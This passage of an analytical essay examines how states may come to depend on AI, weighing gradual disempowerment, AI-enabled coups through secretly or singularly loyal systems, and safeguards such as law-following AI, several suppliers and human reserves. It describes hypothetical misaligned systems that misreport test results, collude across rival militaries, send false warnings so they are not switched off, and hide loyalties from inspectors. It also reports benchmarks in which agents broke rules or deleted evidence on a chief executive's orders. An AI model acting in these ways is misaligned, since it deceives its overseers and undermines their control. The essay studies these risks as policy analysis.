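Kulveit and colleagues say their argument does not require AI systems to scheme or seize power. The drift away from human interests can happen while each system follows its instructions exactly. This limited claim is plausible. In the earlier example of the polluting waterworks, the mayor could not close the pipes even though they had no aims.

But when an AI system is obedient, the resistance to shutting it down comes from people, such as the firms that profit from it, the ministries that would lose capacity and the voters whose pensions it funds. States have long experience of overruling people like these. A patient government could also build a substitute before giving the order.

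A misaligned system could interfere with that preparation. It might misreport how well the substitute performed in tests, or advise the government to dismiss the last staff who could do the work by hand. A state can also lose control to a system with no goals of its own, but it then has a much better chance of getting control back. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible". Without misaligned systems, this would be true only if citizens had so little leverage left that no government bothered to reverse the loss. That is a stronger claim than that governments will come to rely on AI.

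### Objections to gradual disempowerment

To the objection that people would notice and stop this, Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes the next replacement easier. They also warn that remedies can backfire. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer starve, but they rely for money on a government that no longer depends on them. This is a fair warning about one remedy, but it does not show that an electorate that saw the danger early would fail to act.

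Sceptics can also point to current employment. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), which responds to claims about losing control of AI in general, mocks predictions that AI will eliminate human jobs by noting that US unemployment was only 4.3%. But in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete, so they would expect good employment figures at first. Employment figures therefore cannot settle the disagreement until quite late. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other measures, such as AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and a steep fall would be evidence for their view.

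If Lindsay is right that human judgment becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier, AI would give soldiers and officials more leverage. Kulveit and colleagues accept that earlier machines worked this way. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do. They expect AI to learn to choose the sum as well. Past automation cannot settle the question, because both sides agree that it still needed human judgment and disagree about whether AI will.

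### Armies that need AI to face other armies' AI

Ajeya Cotra makes the military version of the argument in *Could a company overpower nations?*, an essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. This has already begun with software, where AI systems find security flaws so fast that developers need AI to fix them in time. She expects the same to happen with fraud, propaganda and drones, until every country's military is "wholly dependent" on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries.

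Developers are likely to train all these systems in broadly similar ways, and Cotra thinks this training could easily reward undermining human control. If the American and Chinese military systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals.

If they did, each government would lose its protection against both the other government and its own systems at the same time. Suppose officials in Washington grow suspicious and consider switching their systems off. They need to know whether China would attack while the defences were down, but they rely on the systems they suspect to watch China. A false warning from those systems could be enough to keep them running. Officials in Beijing would face the same choice with the same poor information. The two governments could help each other only if they could talk and verify claims without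 using the systems.

For this to happen, the systems in both countries would have to be misaligned, exchange messages across military networks that each side tries to isolate, and trust each other enough to make a bargain. Similar training makes it more likely that both are misaligned, but it does not give them a way to communicate or make them trust each other. Experiments can partly answer whether AI systems act together against people. Misalignment alone would be serious, because a state whose army depends on a misaligned system is in trouble whatever its rival's system does.

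Cotra also thinks that competition could leave a state with only one useful supplier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been within a few months of one another. But if AI begins to speed up AI research, the same number of months will mean a larger gap in ability. With research running ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old speed. Amazon's cloud was a good substitute for Microsoft's, but the second-best model might then be no substitute for the best. Cotra says people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". (If the models obeyed the company's chief executive, this would become a takeover by a few people using AI, which calls for a separate argument.)

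### Whether states can stop part-way

All of this assumes that competition pushes states towards full reliance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, expects rivalry between the United States and China to override normal safety considerations, according to a summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two "barely controlled" races, one among companies and one between the superpowers, and saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement.

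Stopping half-way is difficult, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a headquarters has 100 people who each do one unit of work a day by hand, and the model makes each person 6.7 times as fast, as in the Army's cyber workflow.

| Staff who use the model | Units of work a day | Share of the work done with the model | Share of output left if the model goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0% | 100% |
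| Half | 383 | 87% | 26% |
| All | 667 | 100% | 15% |

If half the staff work by hand, the headquarters does only 57% as much as a rival that uses the model for everything, and it still loses about three-quarters of its output when the model becomes unavailable. Limiting the number of users therefore reduces output a lot and adds little independence. The table exaggerates the pressure to use the model in one respect, because it assumes that the extra work is worth doing. Writing nearly seven times as many reports doesn't make a headquarters nearly seven times as effective in battle. Like the police example, the table also assumes that staff can still work by hand.

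Competition also gives armies a reason to limit their dependence, because an army that cannot work without a system gives its enemy an obvious target. Russian forces learned this when Ukraine asked SpaceX to cut them off from Starlink. They kept some ability to fight because they still had radios and cables. A commander who cares only about winning therefore has a reason to pay for a backup, though it helps only in a crisis, while AI helps every day. Commanders may not get to choose what their soldiers depend on. Starlink and Telegram were never official parts of Russian military communications, but soldiers adopted them because the army's own system still did not fully work after years of testing and hundreds of billions of roubles.

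A second company's model is a good backup against a refusal to serve, but the state needs older software or people who still practise the work in case both models share a fault. The older software and the people are expensive to keep because they will usually do the job more slowly than the model.

Civilian offices can stop replacing people with AI earlier than armies can. Slow courts do not put a country at immediate risk of invasion, so a parliament can require human judges and tax inspectors if it is willing to pay for them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that slow administration weakens the economy and eventually the army too. That may be true, but a parliament would have years to decide, while the troops at Beryslav had less than a day.

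## The view that control passes to the few who command the AI

Even if AI systems always obeyed, it would matter whom they obeyed. Some writers expect humans to keep command of armed force, but expect those humans to be a president, a few generals or the head of an AI company. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research institute on AI strategy. They think a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

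A president whose army cannot disobey has more power to compel than any president today, which could look like a success for state control. But the law that lets a president command the army also lets voters remove the president and courts overrule an order. A president who uses obedient machines to stay in office after losing an election can still compel everyone else, but voters and courts can no longer enforce those limits. Davidson and his co-authors call such a seizure "wholly illegitimate". Weber's test was looser, because he thought a ruler's claim was legitimate if enough people accepted it, and a usurper can win acceptance over time. The objection to a coup therefore rests more on law than on Weber's definition.

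### Why rulers have needed other people

Kulveit and colleagues' point that soldiers can refuse orders is also central to this argument. Even dictators need officials and workers, who can refuse too. Forethought's examples include soldiers who refused to help with coups and the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

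The law professor Matthew Tokson applies the same reasoning to the police in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025). He argues that a largely automated police force needs far fewer people to run it, so a commander who wants to monopolise force in a city or a country has fewer officers to win over. At the extreme, one person in control of the system would need no human supporters. A smaller staff also includes fewer potential whistleblowers.

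The fewer helpers a plotter needs, the less likely it is that a refusal will stop the plot. If each helper independently has a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal ruins the plot, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.6% with 100 helpers (0.95¹⁰⁰), 60% with ten, and 86% with three. Real coups survive some refusals, and real officers watch one another before deciding, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

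Tokson's example of human restraint is South Korea in 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff and lawmakers barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. One soldier pointed his rifle at an opposition spokeswoman who had grabbed it, but backed down when she asked whether he was ashamed. Tokson writes that shame will not stop an automated system. That is true of a system that obeys whoever holds the controls, though a government could buy one that does not. Most of the police robots he lists patrol, film or open doors, but some in China can knock a suspect over or fire a net.

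### A head of state with a loyal army

Forethought calls an AI workforce "singularly loyal" if it obeys one person or a small group. In one of its scenarios, tension with a rival power is rising, and the armed forces buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers hurriedly train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. If the head of state later gives an illegal order, such as to surround the legislature, the robots may carry it out, and the soldiers who might have refused will have been replaced.

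In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson says that current US law might allow military robots to follow the president's instructions alone. A president could therefore prepare for a coup openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step.

The president might not need the whole army either. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another and so join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won, and people believe the announcement when nobody contradicts it. Davidson thinks a tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest did nothing. He expects the same of military AI systems if 10% were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% stood aside during a constitutional crisis. On this reasoning, a rule that military AI must stay out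 of politics could help the plotter, because systems that followed it would not resist the coup.

Forethought also describes a coup that doesn't require robots. In this scenario, officers depend on AI for advice, and most of them consult the same system. A few conspirators hack it so that it tells everyone the coup already has the army's support. The officers could call one another to check, but their colleagues would have been told the same thing.

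### A company chief with secretly loyal systems

A company chief has no legal claim on the army's obedience and would have to hide what the systems were for. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. It is deliberately built into an AI system, whereas misalignment is accidental. A secret loyalty goes further than a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs, because a secretly loyal system would look for ways to help its real master in situations nobody had planned for.

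In Forethought's main example, a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions, so no human is left to notice what he asks for. He orders these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models design their successors, pass the loyalty on and try hard to pass safety tests. Eventually the armed forces buy systems that the company's models have designed. Military inspectors test them and find no secret loyalty, perhaps because only the company has the expertise to detect it. Once enough of the systems are in service, the chief executive can order them to seize power. A state that inspects only the systems it buys would not examine the models in which the loyalty was introduced, several generations earlier.

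Davidson himself sees large technical obstacles. The company could not predict how customers and its remaining employees would test the models, and it would have to destroy its training records. Someone might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy. Armed forces will also use hundreds of AI systems specialised for different equipment, and Davidson doesn't know whether a model that helped to design them could keep them all under hidden control. According to Forethought, the deception that developers could train into a model as of April 2025 was basic and easy to discover.

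Filan also objected that an executive who has just shown that a model can hide its loyalties has reason to fear that it is hiding some of its own. Davidson replied that the company could teach a model to pass outside auditors' tests while keeping harder tests that the model had never been trained on. He also expects companies to deploy their models widely despite some risk of misalignment, whether or not anyone plans a coup. But he conceded that a plotter would have to push the model into the armed forces faster than rival companies did, and that an executive who worried about misalignment would hesitate to do that.

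### Exclusive access

Either plot becomes easier if the plotter has much better AI than everyone else. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. Each copy would work nearly five times as many hours a year as an employee, making the total equivalent to 5 million to 50 billion workers. The low estimate is a quarter of the world's about 20 million full-time researchers, and the high one is 2,500 times their number. At the low end, governments and rival companies could still outnumber the plotter's workforce, but that might not protect them if the copies were also far more skilled, as Forethought expects.

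With a workforce near the high end, a company chief could do without the army. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research and fills new factories with robots that can do almost any job. When officials try to split up the company because they worry about its monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build swarms of tiny drones to disable military and political leaders. This executive resembles the corporate warlord that Smith warned about. A government would probably notice the factories long before the drones existed, but it might see no reason to act while the factories were making ordinary goods.

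### What the argument assumes

These scenarios all require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Some also need robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers, which Forethought says will take significant technical progress. Singular and secret loyalties matter only if governments and armies deploy AI systems widely.

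The argument does not require developers to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims they intend. If they solve it, they can align a system to one person. If they fail without noticing, a plotter could stage a coup with systems that only pretend to be loyal, and might rule until the systems seized power for themselves. Only obvious misalignment would be likely to deter plotters. Fixing the misalignment that worries Cotra would therefore leave this danger in place and make the plotter's systems more dependable.

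Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which introduces another interview with him, gives 10% over the next 30 years. He explained the figure to Filan by supposing that a coup needs two steps, each with a 40% chance, which gives 16%. He then wondered whether to add the chances for the company and presidential routes, which would give about 32%. His reasoning supports taking the risk seriously but is too imprecise to favor 10% over 30%.

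### How often soldiers refuse

Soldiers have only sometimes refused to help people seize or keep power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, and in each of them enough soldiers obeyed or stood aside. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) covers forty "dictator's endgames" from 1946 to 2014, in which a dictator facing mass protest depended on the army to survive. Some armies used violence against the protesters and others abandoned the dictator. The type of regime and the army's history of human rights abuses explained much of the difference.

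Self-interest mattered too. The same researchers examined Sudan in 1985, Burma in 1988 and East Germany in 1989. According to the German institute GIGA's summary of their findings, dictators fell when they could not convincingly promise military leaders money and political rewards, or threaten them with severe enough consequences for defecting. So an army may refuse orders as much because the rewards are inadequate as out of conscience, but the need to keep providing rewards still limits a ruler.

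Croissant and colleagues selected protests that had already faced at least medium-scale repression, because they assumed that rulers turn to the army only after the civilian security forces fail. If automated policing worked as well as Tokson fears, fewer rulers would need the army to suppress protests.

Soldiers' refusal to help seize power is most dependable in established democracies, where military coups are very rare. Davidson says American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Automating the military would therefore remove more protection in the United States than in a country whose soldiers often help overthrow governments. But soldiers have less chance to refuse when a leader removes checks one at a time, as in Venezuela.

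A ruler also has to govern after the coup. Davidson describes a military regime in Ghana that handed back power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. He expects AI to weaken this check by replacing the people who stop cooperating. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, likewise suggests that states with robot soldiers may no longer need to be popular. One reader objected that a ruler cannot get much out of a modern economy without the population's consent, and that no number of robots could secure a mine against hostile locals unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel them. This objection is strong while the economy needs people, but it weakens as machines take over their work, and it is little reassurance if the ruler is willing to kill.

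### Whether anyone would act in time

Speed helps only if someone can obstruct the order. South Korea's lawmakers succeeded with only hours to resist, partly because the soldiers held back, while opponents in Venezuela lost despite having years.

A court can rule quickly, as a judge did in siding with Anthropic in March 2026, but it needs officials to carry out its ruling. In Forethought's scenario, a president fills the government with loyal AI, and the judges come under pressure and let the president proceed.

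Rival companies may be a better safeguard against a coup by a company. Davidson thinks two independent developers would provide much of the protection, because each could check the other's models for secret loyalties, and one company's system could shut down a robot controlled by the other's. Rival companies would offer less protection against a coup by a president, since Davidson expects companies to be in a weak position if the government demands AI without safeguards.

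Other countries have few good options. They could refuse to sell AI to a country at risk of a coup, but Davidson expects this would only cause a delay, because China would eventually sell its own AI. If the coup happened in the United States, allied governments might be buying their most capable AI from the person they wanted to resist. Davidson thinks a dictator there could force American companies to charge the rest of the world extortionate prices.

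### The Party's army in China

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, so if one man took control, he would take it from the Party's own leadership. Davidson considers the risk of a coup very large in China and Russia because their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power. He adds that a coup there might only cement the existing system.

Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands China's army. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports that by August 2026 his purges had left two of the commission's seven members, Xi and a career discipline inspector. Lim believes Xi distrusts his officers and hopes AI can compensate for the ones he has removed.

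The army's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, keeps publishing the opposite view. Lim counted 45 articles that reserved the final decision for a human commander in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase, while the newspaper's coverage of AI grew 2.6-fold. An article from 31 December 2024 called AI a "tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The usual argument is that only a human can bear responsibility for war. Arguments about operations outnumber those about Party control by more than 20 to one.

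Because the army's leadership decides what gets printed, Lim's keyword counts cannot establish what officers believe. He suggests that defending the commander's authority may also protect professional officers against political leaders. If so, it gives officers a safe way to argue that Xi should have to rely on them.

Xi might also get less from AI than he hopes. Systems that assess readiness or supplies rely on officers' reports, and officers who have seen their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate. At the end of 2025, the commission warned in its rules against "fabricated training results". Yet Lim found no article that connected the purges with both false reports and the data that military AI learns from. Systems that use sensors, such as undersea tracking, are less exposed to false reports. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*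 that *PLA Daily* has separately warned about AI that alters facts to match its user's biases. A leader who replaced his officers with such systems could have complete command of the army but a poor idea of what it could do.

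## The view that control can be kept by design

Forethought's researchers think countermeasures could reduce the risk of AI-enabled coups "to very low levels" if work on them starts now. Several legal scholars are similarly hopeful about government AI in general. They expect states to depend on AI and think this is safe as long as no single supplier, commander or system can disable or capture the enforcement apparatus. Their proposals concern what a state should buy, build and forbid before a crisis, because during one it may be too late to find a second supplier or retrain staff.

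### AI that refuses illegal orders

Law-following AI means AI systems designed to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want a government's AI agents to be loyal to the officials they work for, but only within the law. Such an agent would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out a lawful order. They contrast this agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever its boss is likely to benefit even after any legal penalty.

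In older proposals, engineers would translate a few statutes into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read laws as they are written. An agent could look up the relevant law, reason about it, and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Before an agency gave an agent a sensitive job, someone would have to demonstrate that the agent obeys the law "even when instructed not to" (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*). Courts could strike down regulations issued by an agent that breaks the law when told to, and chip makers might be able to design chips that run only certified agents.

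The measure is mainly meant to stop a ruler from using machines to do what soldiers and officials might refuse. It would also protect people from minor officials. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. In the United States today, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he couldn't sue the agent, because it is not a legal person, or the medical staff it had deceived. In some states, he couldn't sue the state either.

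This is why they want to build obedience to the law into the agent instead of relying on punishment afterwards. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that scholars at the workshop disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies' AI agents, but that few disputed that the threat of liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

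The main drawback is delay, since an agent that asked a human lawyer about every legal question would lose much of its advantage over a person. The delay should shrink as models get better at law. According to Lawfare, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, and by 2025 OpenAI's o3 was earning several A+ grades. Agents that followed every rule to the letter would also make life harder for everyone, because legislators write some rules without expecting officials to enforce them fully. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore start with the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and might let an agent take some legal risks.

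### Who tells the system what the law is

An agent that refuses illegal orders needs a way to decide which orders are illegal. If it used its own judgment, it might reach a conclusion that no lawyer shares and act on it across a whole ministry. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. In making these predictions, the agent would have to ignore some ways of winning, such as bribing the judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to issue a pardon. Prediction is also little help with the many rules that bind a government but are unlikely to come before a court.

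Forethought considers other ways for AI systems to interpret rules and finds dangers in each. If the systems follow what a rule's writer meant, the writer may have intentions that nobody else can see in the text. If they follow an official committee's interpretation, the committee could stage a coup just by issuing interpretations. Human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government, but a system trained to defer to the court would not. Forethought doesn't choose between these methods, but recommends a huge effort to find strange and controversial cases in advance and test the models on them.

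O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar danger in lower courts. If one district judge could change how every government agent reads a law, people would put great pressure on that judge, and an honest mistake would affect all of those agents at once. They suggest giving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

A ruler who changes the law first is harder to guard against. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which O'Keefe contributed, counts it as an advantage that the rules an AI system follows would update "automatically" when the law changes. In a working democracy it is an advantage, because parliament could change what the machines do without asking the company that made them. But a leader who controls parliament could legalise an order and have the machines carry it out the same day. Law-following AI could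 stop a president from sending robots to surround the legislature, but it would do little against a leader who dismantles checks one at a time by legal means, as in Venezuela.

American presidents may not need a new law. They can interpret existing law, usually through Justice Department lawyers, in ways that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents that sometimes refuse to follow those interpretations. If Congress couldn't, presidents could declare their own orders legal.

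Kolt and colleagues also leave open whether AI systems should carry out unjust or oppressive laws. They warn that systems that never resisted the law could create even harder problems, since breaking a law is sometimes the right thing to do. They raise a more practical question for states that buy AI abroad, which is whether a system should follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are or where its developer is based. A French police force would need an American model to follow French law even when an American court disagreed.

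### How well current agents obey

Current agents often break rules without being told to. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether agents respect websites' bans on scraping, the automated copying of a site's contents. Agents given neutral instructions obeyed the bans less than 5% of the time.

Telling AI agents to follow rules doesn't reliably make them comply. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tested agents and people on three commercial tasks. They could complete the tasks with permitted material, but material they had no right to use was also available. Agents and people broke the rules about equally often under neutral instructions. When the researchers told both to respect intellectual property, the agents were substantially more likely than the people to choose copyrighted material.

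Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for a company. Financial incentives, managers' demands and pressure from employees each caused large failures to comply. Writing the rule into a model's standing instructions was not enough on its own to make it obey. Specifying the penalty for breaking a rule could reduce compliance, because some models then weighed the penalty against the benefit, as O'Keefe and colleagues' henchman would, and chose to break the rule.

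*I must delete the evidence* (2026) is the closest test of how AI agents would respond to a corrupt commander. In its scenario, a chief executive gives agents criminal instructions, including to delete incriminating messages. In ten runs per model, Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and Grok-4 refused half the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently refused, and Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities.

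None of these agents held government power, and ignoring a website's terms is very different from helping a coup. Still, the results show that a state can't assume the agents it buys will follow the law. Developers may still be able to build agents that do, and Claude's refusals suggest that training can make a large difference. But O'Keefe and colleagues want agents that follow the law rigorously, and consistent refusals in one scenario are weak evidence that an agent would do so, especially if a president's staff can try thousands of wordings.

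### Several suppliers

A state can also avoid relying on any one company's training. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent providers, so that a company whose systems are secretly loyal to it could not seize power with those systems alone. One company's systems can also monitor another's. The providers must not all use one developer's models to design their products, because that developer could then corrupt all of them. In ordinary times, having several providers also protects the state if one goes bankrupt or refuses to serve it.

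The state has to pay for capacity it normally doesn't use. If three suppliers each do a third of the work and one fails, the other two must each do half, so the state needs to reserve 150% of the capacity it uses. To survive the loss of two suppliers, it needs to reserve 300%. The replacements must also have already passed their security checks, which took 29 weeks for ChatGPT at the Pentagon.

How much safety this buys depends on whether the suppliers fail for separate reasons. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of failing the state in any year, either by cutting off service or because its model turns out to be unsafe to use. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is

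0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or once in 8,000 years on average.

Now suppose that half of each supplier's 5% comes from a shared cause that disables all three at once. The shared cause strikes in 2.5% of years. In the other years, each supplier has about a 2.56% chance of failing on its own, which keeps its total at 5%. The chance that all three fail is now

0.025 + 0.975 × 0.0256³ ≈ 0.025,

or once in 40 years. This is 200 times as likely as when the failures were independent.

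| | One supplier | Three suppliers, independent failures | Three suppliers, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails in a year | 5% | 14.3% | 9.8% |
| All fail in the same year | 5% | 0.0125% | 2.5% |
| All fail together at least once in ten years | 40% | 0.1% | 22% |

With a shared cause of failure, adding the second and third suppliers only halves the risk of losing everything. Adding seven more would barely help, because the shared cause would disable all ten. Even if it accounted for only a tenth of each supplier's failures, the chance of losing all three would be about 0.5% a year, or 40 times what it would be if their failures were independent.

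Similar training could plausibly give different companies' models the same faults. According to Kolt and colleagues, developers of systems like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly train them by having people or other AI models rate their answers, then adjusting the systems to produce higher-rated ones. If raters tend to prefer a confident report to an honest admission of failure, all three companies' models could learn to hide their mistakes. If they did, officials who noticed the problem in one model and switched to another would get the same fault. Cotra's fear that the American and Chinese military systems might both be misaligned is also based on similar training.

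Nobody knows what share of failures would have a common cause, and one half is only an assumption. The results of *I must delete the evidence* suggest that some failures would, but not all. Claude refused orders that other companies' models followed, so the companies' models do not all have the same faults. But a state that had chosen Amazon, Z.ai and DeepSeek as its three suppliers would have found that all three companies' models broke the law in at least nine runs out of ten.

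A government outside the United States could buy models from three American companies and lose access to all three through one export-control directive, a US order that restricts foreigners' access to a technology. An open model running on the government's own computers would be a better third model than another American subscription, even if it were less capable.

More suppliers also make it more likely that at least one of them is compromised. With three equal suppliers, a company whose systems were secretly loyal to it would control a third of the automated force. Davidson thinks a tenth could be enough for a coup if everyone else stood aside. Buying from several companies therefore protects against a coup only if the other companies' systems would act to stop it.

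### Rules inside the companies

Forethought also wants to make secret loyalties harder to build. Different human teams would control different stages of a model's development, and several people would review all the code. Staff would record a digital fingerprint of the finished model and check regularly that it had not changed. Developers would train models that do AI research to refuse to build in secret loyalties, and would log what people asked the models to do. Outside auditors would look for problems the staff had missed.

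These rules are meant to stop an executive from secretly corrupting a model. They would slow research, and some would get in the way of legitimate work. For example, researchers who study how to detect a secret loyalty may need to create one first. Forethought suggests letting them do so, but reviewing the logs afterwards or requiring several people to sign off.

An executive with enough authority could abolish the rules, though colleagues would probably notice. The fingerprint can only detect changes made to the model after training, so it will still match if the loyalty was already there.

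Forethought's researchers also want to prevent anyone from having much better AI than everyone else. They want developers to share strategically skilled models as widely as possible, ideally with the public. Models that are good at hacking would go first to the people who secure critical systems, and several government bodies would oversee the use of AI to develop weapons. Sharing reduces the advantage of a plotter inside an AI company, but a dangerous model shared too widely may reach criminals or foreign enemies.

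### A limit on how much force one person can direct

Even if an army's suppliers are honest, a president could still misuse it, so Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Lower-ranking officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general would have to go through them to use large numbers. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together only after several people approved the order. Major changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

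Both arrangements would restore the need to persuade other people, and how many depends on the share of the forces one person may command. If a tenth of the forces is enough for a coup, a plotter would need to recruit only one other officer under a 5% limit, but nine under a 1% limit.

Low limits make an army slower and harder to coordinate. An officer who needs three approvals while missiles are approaching will be too late, so the army would have to exempt air defence and similar uses, and plotters might try to misuse the exemptions. The limit also fails if one leader appoints all the officers, as Xi's purges of China's military leadership show. Someone who can update the software that counts approvals may be able to remove the requirement. Forethought adds that regulators should consider machines' capabilities as well as their intended uses, since someone might quickly convert a fleet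 of factory robots to military use.

### People who can work without AI

If every AI supplier fails at once, the state has only its people and its older machines. A human-staffed reserve would consist of soldiers, police and officials who can do the most important work without AI. Forethought suggests one role for this reserve, which its researchers describe as speculative. Only the human army would deal with an uprising by humans. Autonomous weapons could fight abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but would never fire on the country's own citizens. A ruler who wanted to suppress protests would then still need willing soldiers.

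The headquarters in the earlier example could keep a reserve by having everyone work by hand one day in twenty. Average output would fall by only 4%, from 667 units a day to about 639, whereas keeping half the staff off AI reduced it by over 40%. But if the model became unavailable, output would still fall to 15% of normal. Since practice would preserve only a small part of the work, officials need to decide beforehand which part. A sensible choice would be whatever they need to disconnect a faulty system and keep order while they replace it.

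The 15% figure depends on the practice being realistic. If the staff's maps, payroll and radios also run on AI, the staff will learn little from a monthly exercise that leaves those systems switched on. The reserve could also lose its funding, because it looks like waste in every year that nothing goes wrong. Human soldiers are an imperfect safeguard, since they have often gone along with coups.

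The reserve may also be too weak to fight machines. This is a reason for another Forethought proposal, a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons. Humans would control the switch, and it would work through fixed code instead of the AI's judgment. A small human force with a working off-switch could stop an army it could not defeat in combat. But an enemy who stole the codes could stop that army too. The switch also offers no protection against a president who is the only person allowed to use it.

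### State ownership

A government that doesn't trust its suppliers could nationalise one, build its own models, or run an open model on its own computers. If it owned the model and the data centre, no outside owner could cut off its service the way the Ukrainian troops near Beryslav were cut off.

The 2026 argument for nationalisation is that AI is like a nuclear weapon, which a state can't safely leave with a private company. It builds on a comparison by Noah Smith, who himself only predicted that states would try to seize frontier AI. The Pentagon took a step towards nationalisation when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Forethought opposes centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, but acknowledges that a single national project might also end the race between companies, spend more on safety and guard its models better against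 theft.

Dean Ball's warning about investors also counts against nationalisation, because a state that takes over successful companies may end up owning a weaker industry. A government project would also have to pay for data centres and persuade engineers to stay.

Forethought objects to a single project out of concern about power. The government and army would have one supplier for all their AI, so a hidden fault or loyalty would be present in all of it. Nobody outside the project would know enough to inspect it, and the project's own inspections would rely on AI systems that might share the loyalty. Nationalising and merging all the developers would move the state from three suppliers back to one in the earlier table.

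Nationalisation would also remove a check on the president. Forethought points out that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, so a contract can forbid uses that would help a coup. If the government owned the supplier, the president could change the rules. But the Pentagon's switch from Anthropic to OpenAI suggests that this check was already weak. Contract terms would restrain a determined government only if all the leading companies insisted on the same ones.

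If a country does centralise development, Forethought prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalisation. Several organisations would sell access to the resulting models, and courts, legislative committees and ideally allied governments would oversee the project. The case for state ownership is stronger when the state runs its own model alongside private ones, since this adds a supplier instead of removing several. This is also the only form of state ownership available to most countries, because they have no frontier developer to nationalise. A state-run model would not protect them from misalignment if they used the usual training methods or started from a foreign open model.

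### Rivals that skip the safeguards

All of these measures slow a state down or cost it money, and a rival may skip them. O'Keefe and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant objection to their own proposal. If the United States spends a year proving that its agents obey the law, China could be using its own in the meantime. Suppose an agent cuts a 100-hour job to 15 hours and a legal review adds ten. The job still takes only a quarter of the original time, but a rival that skips the review finishes in 15 hours instead of 25.

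O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they are "optimistic" about designing requirements that let governments adopt AI quickly, though they admit this work remains to be done. They want a minimal set of rules that prevents the worst outcomes, with courts and legislators fixing the rest later. They also argue that requiring AI to follow the law would slow governments less than banning government AI agents altogether, the obvious alternative for people who fear tyranny. Forethought proposes working to make safeguards less burdensome, because a safeguard that hardly slows anyone down is easier to adopt, and a leader who wants to remove it will struggle to find an excuse.

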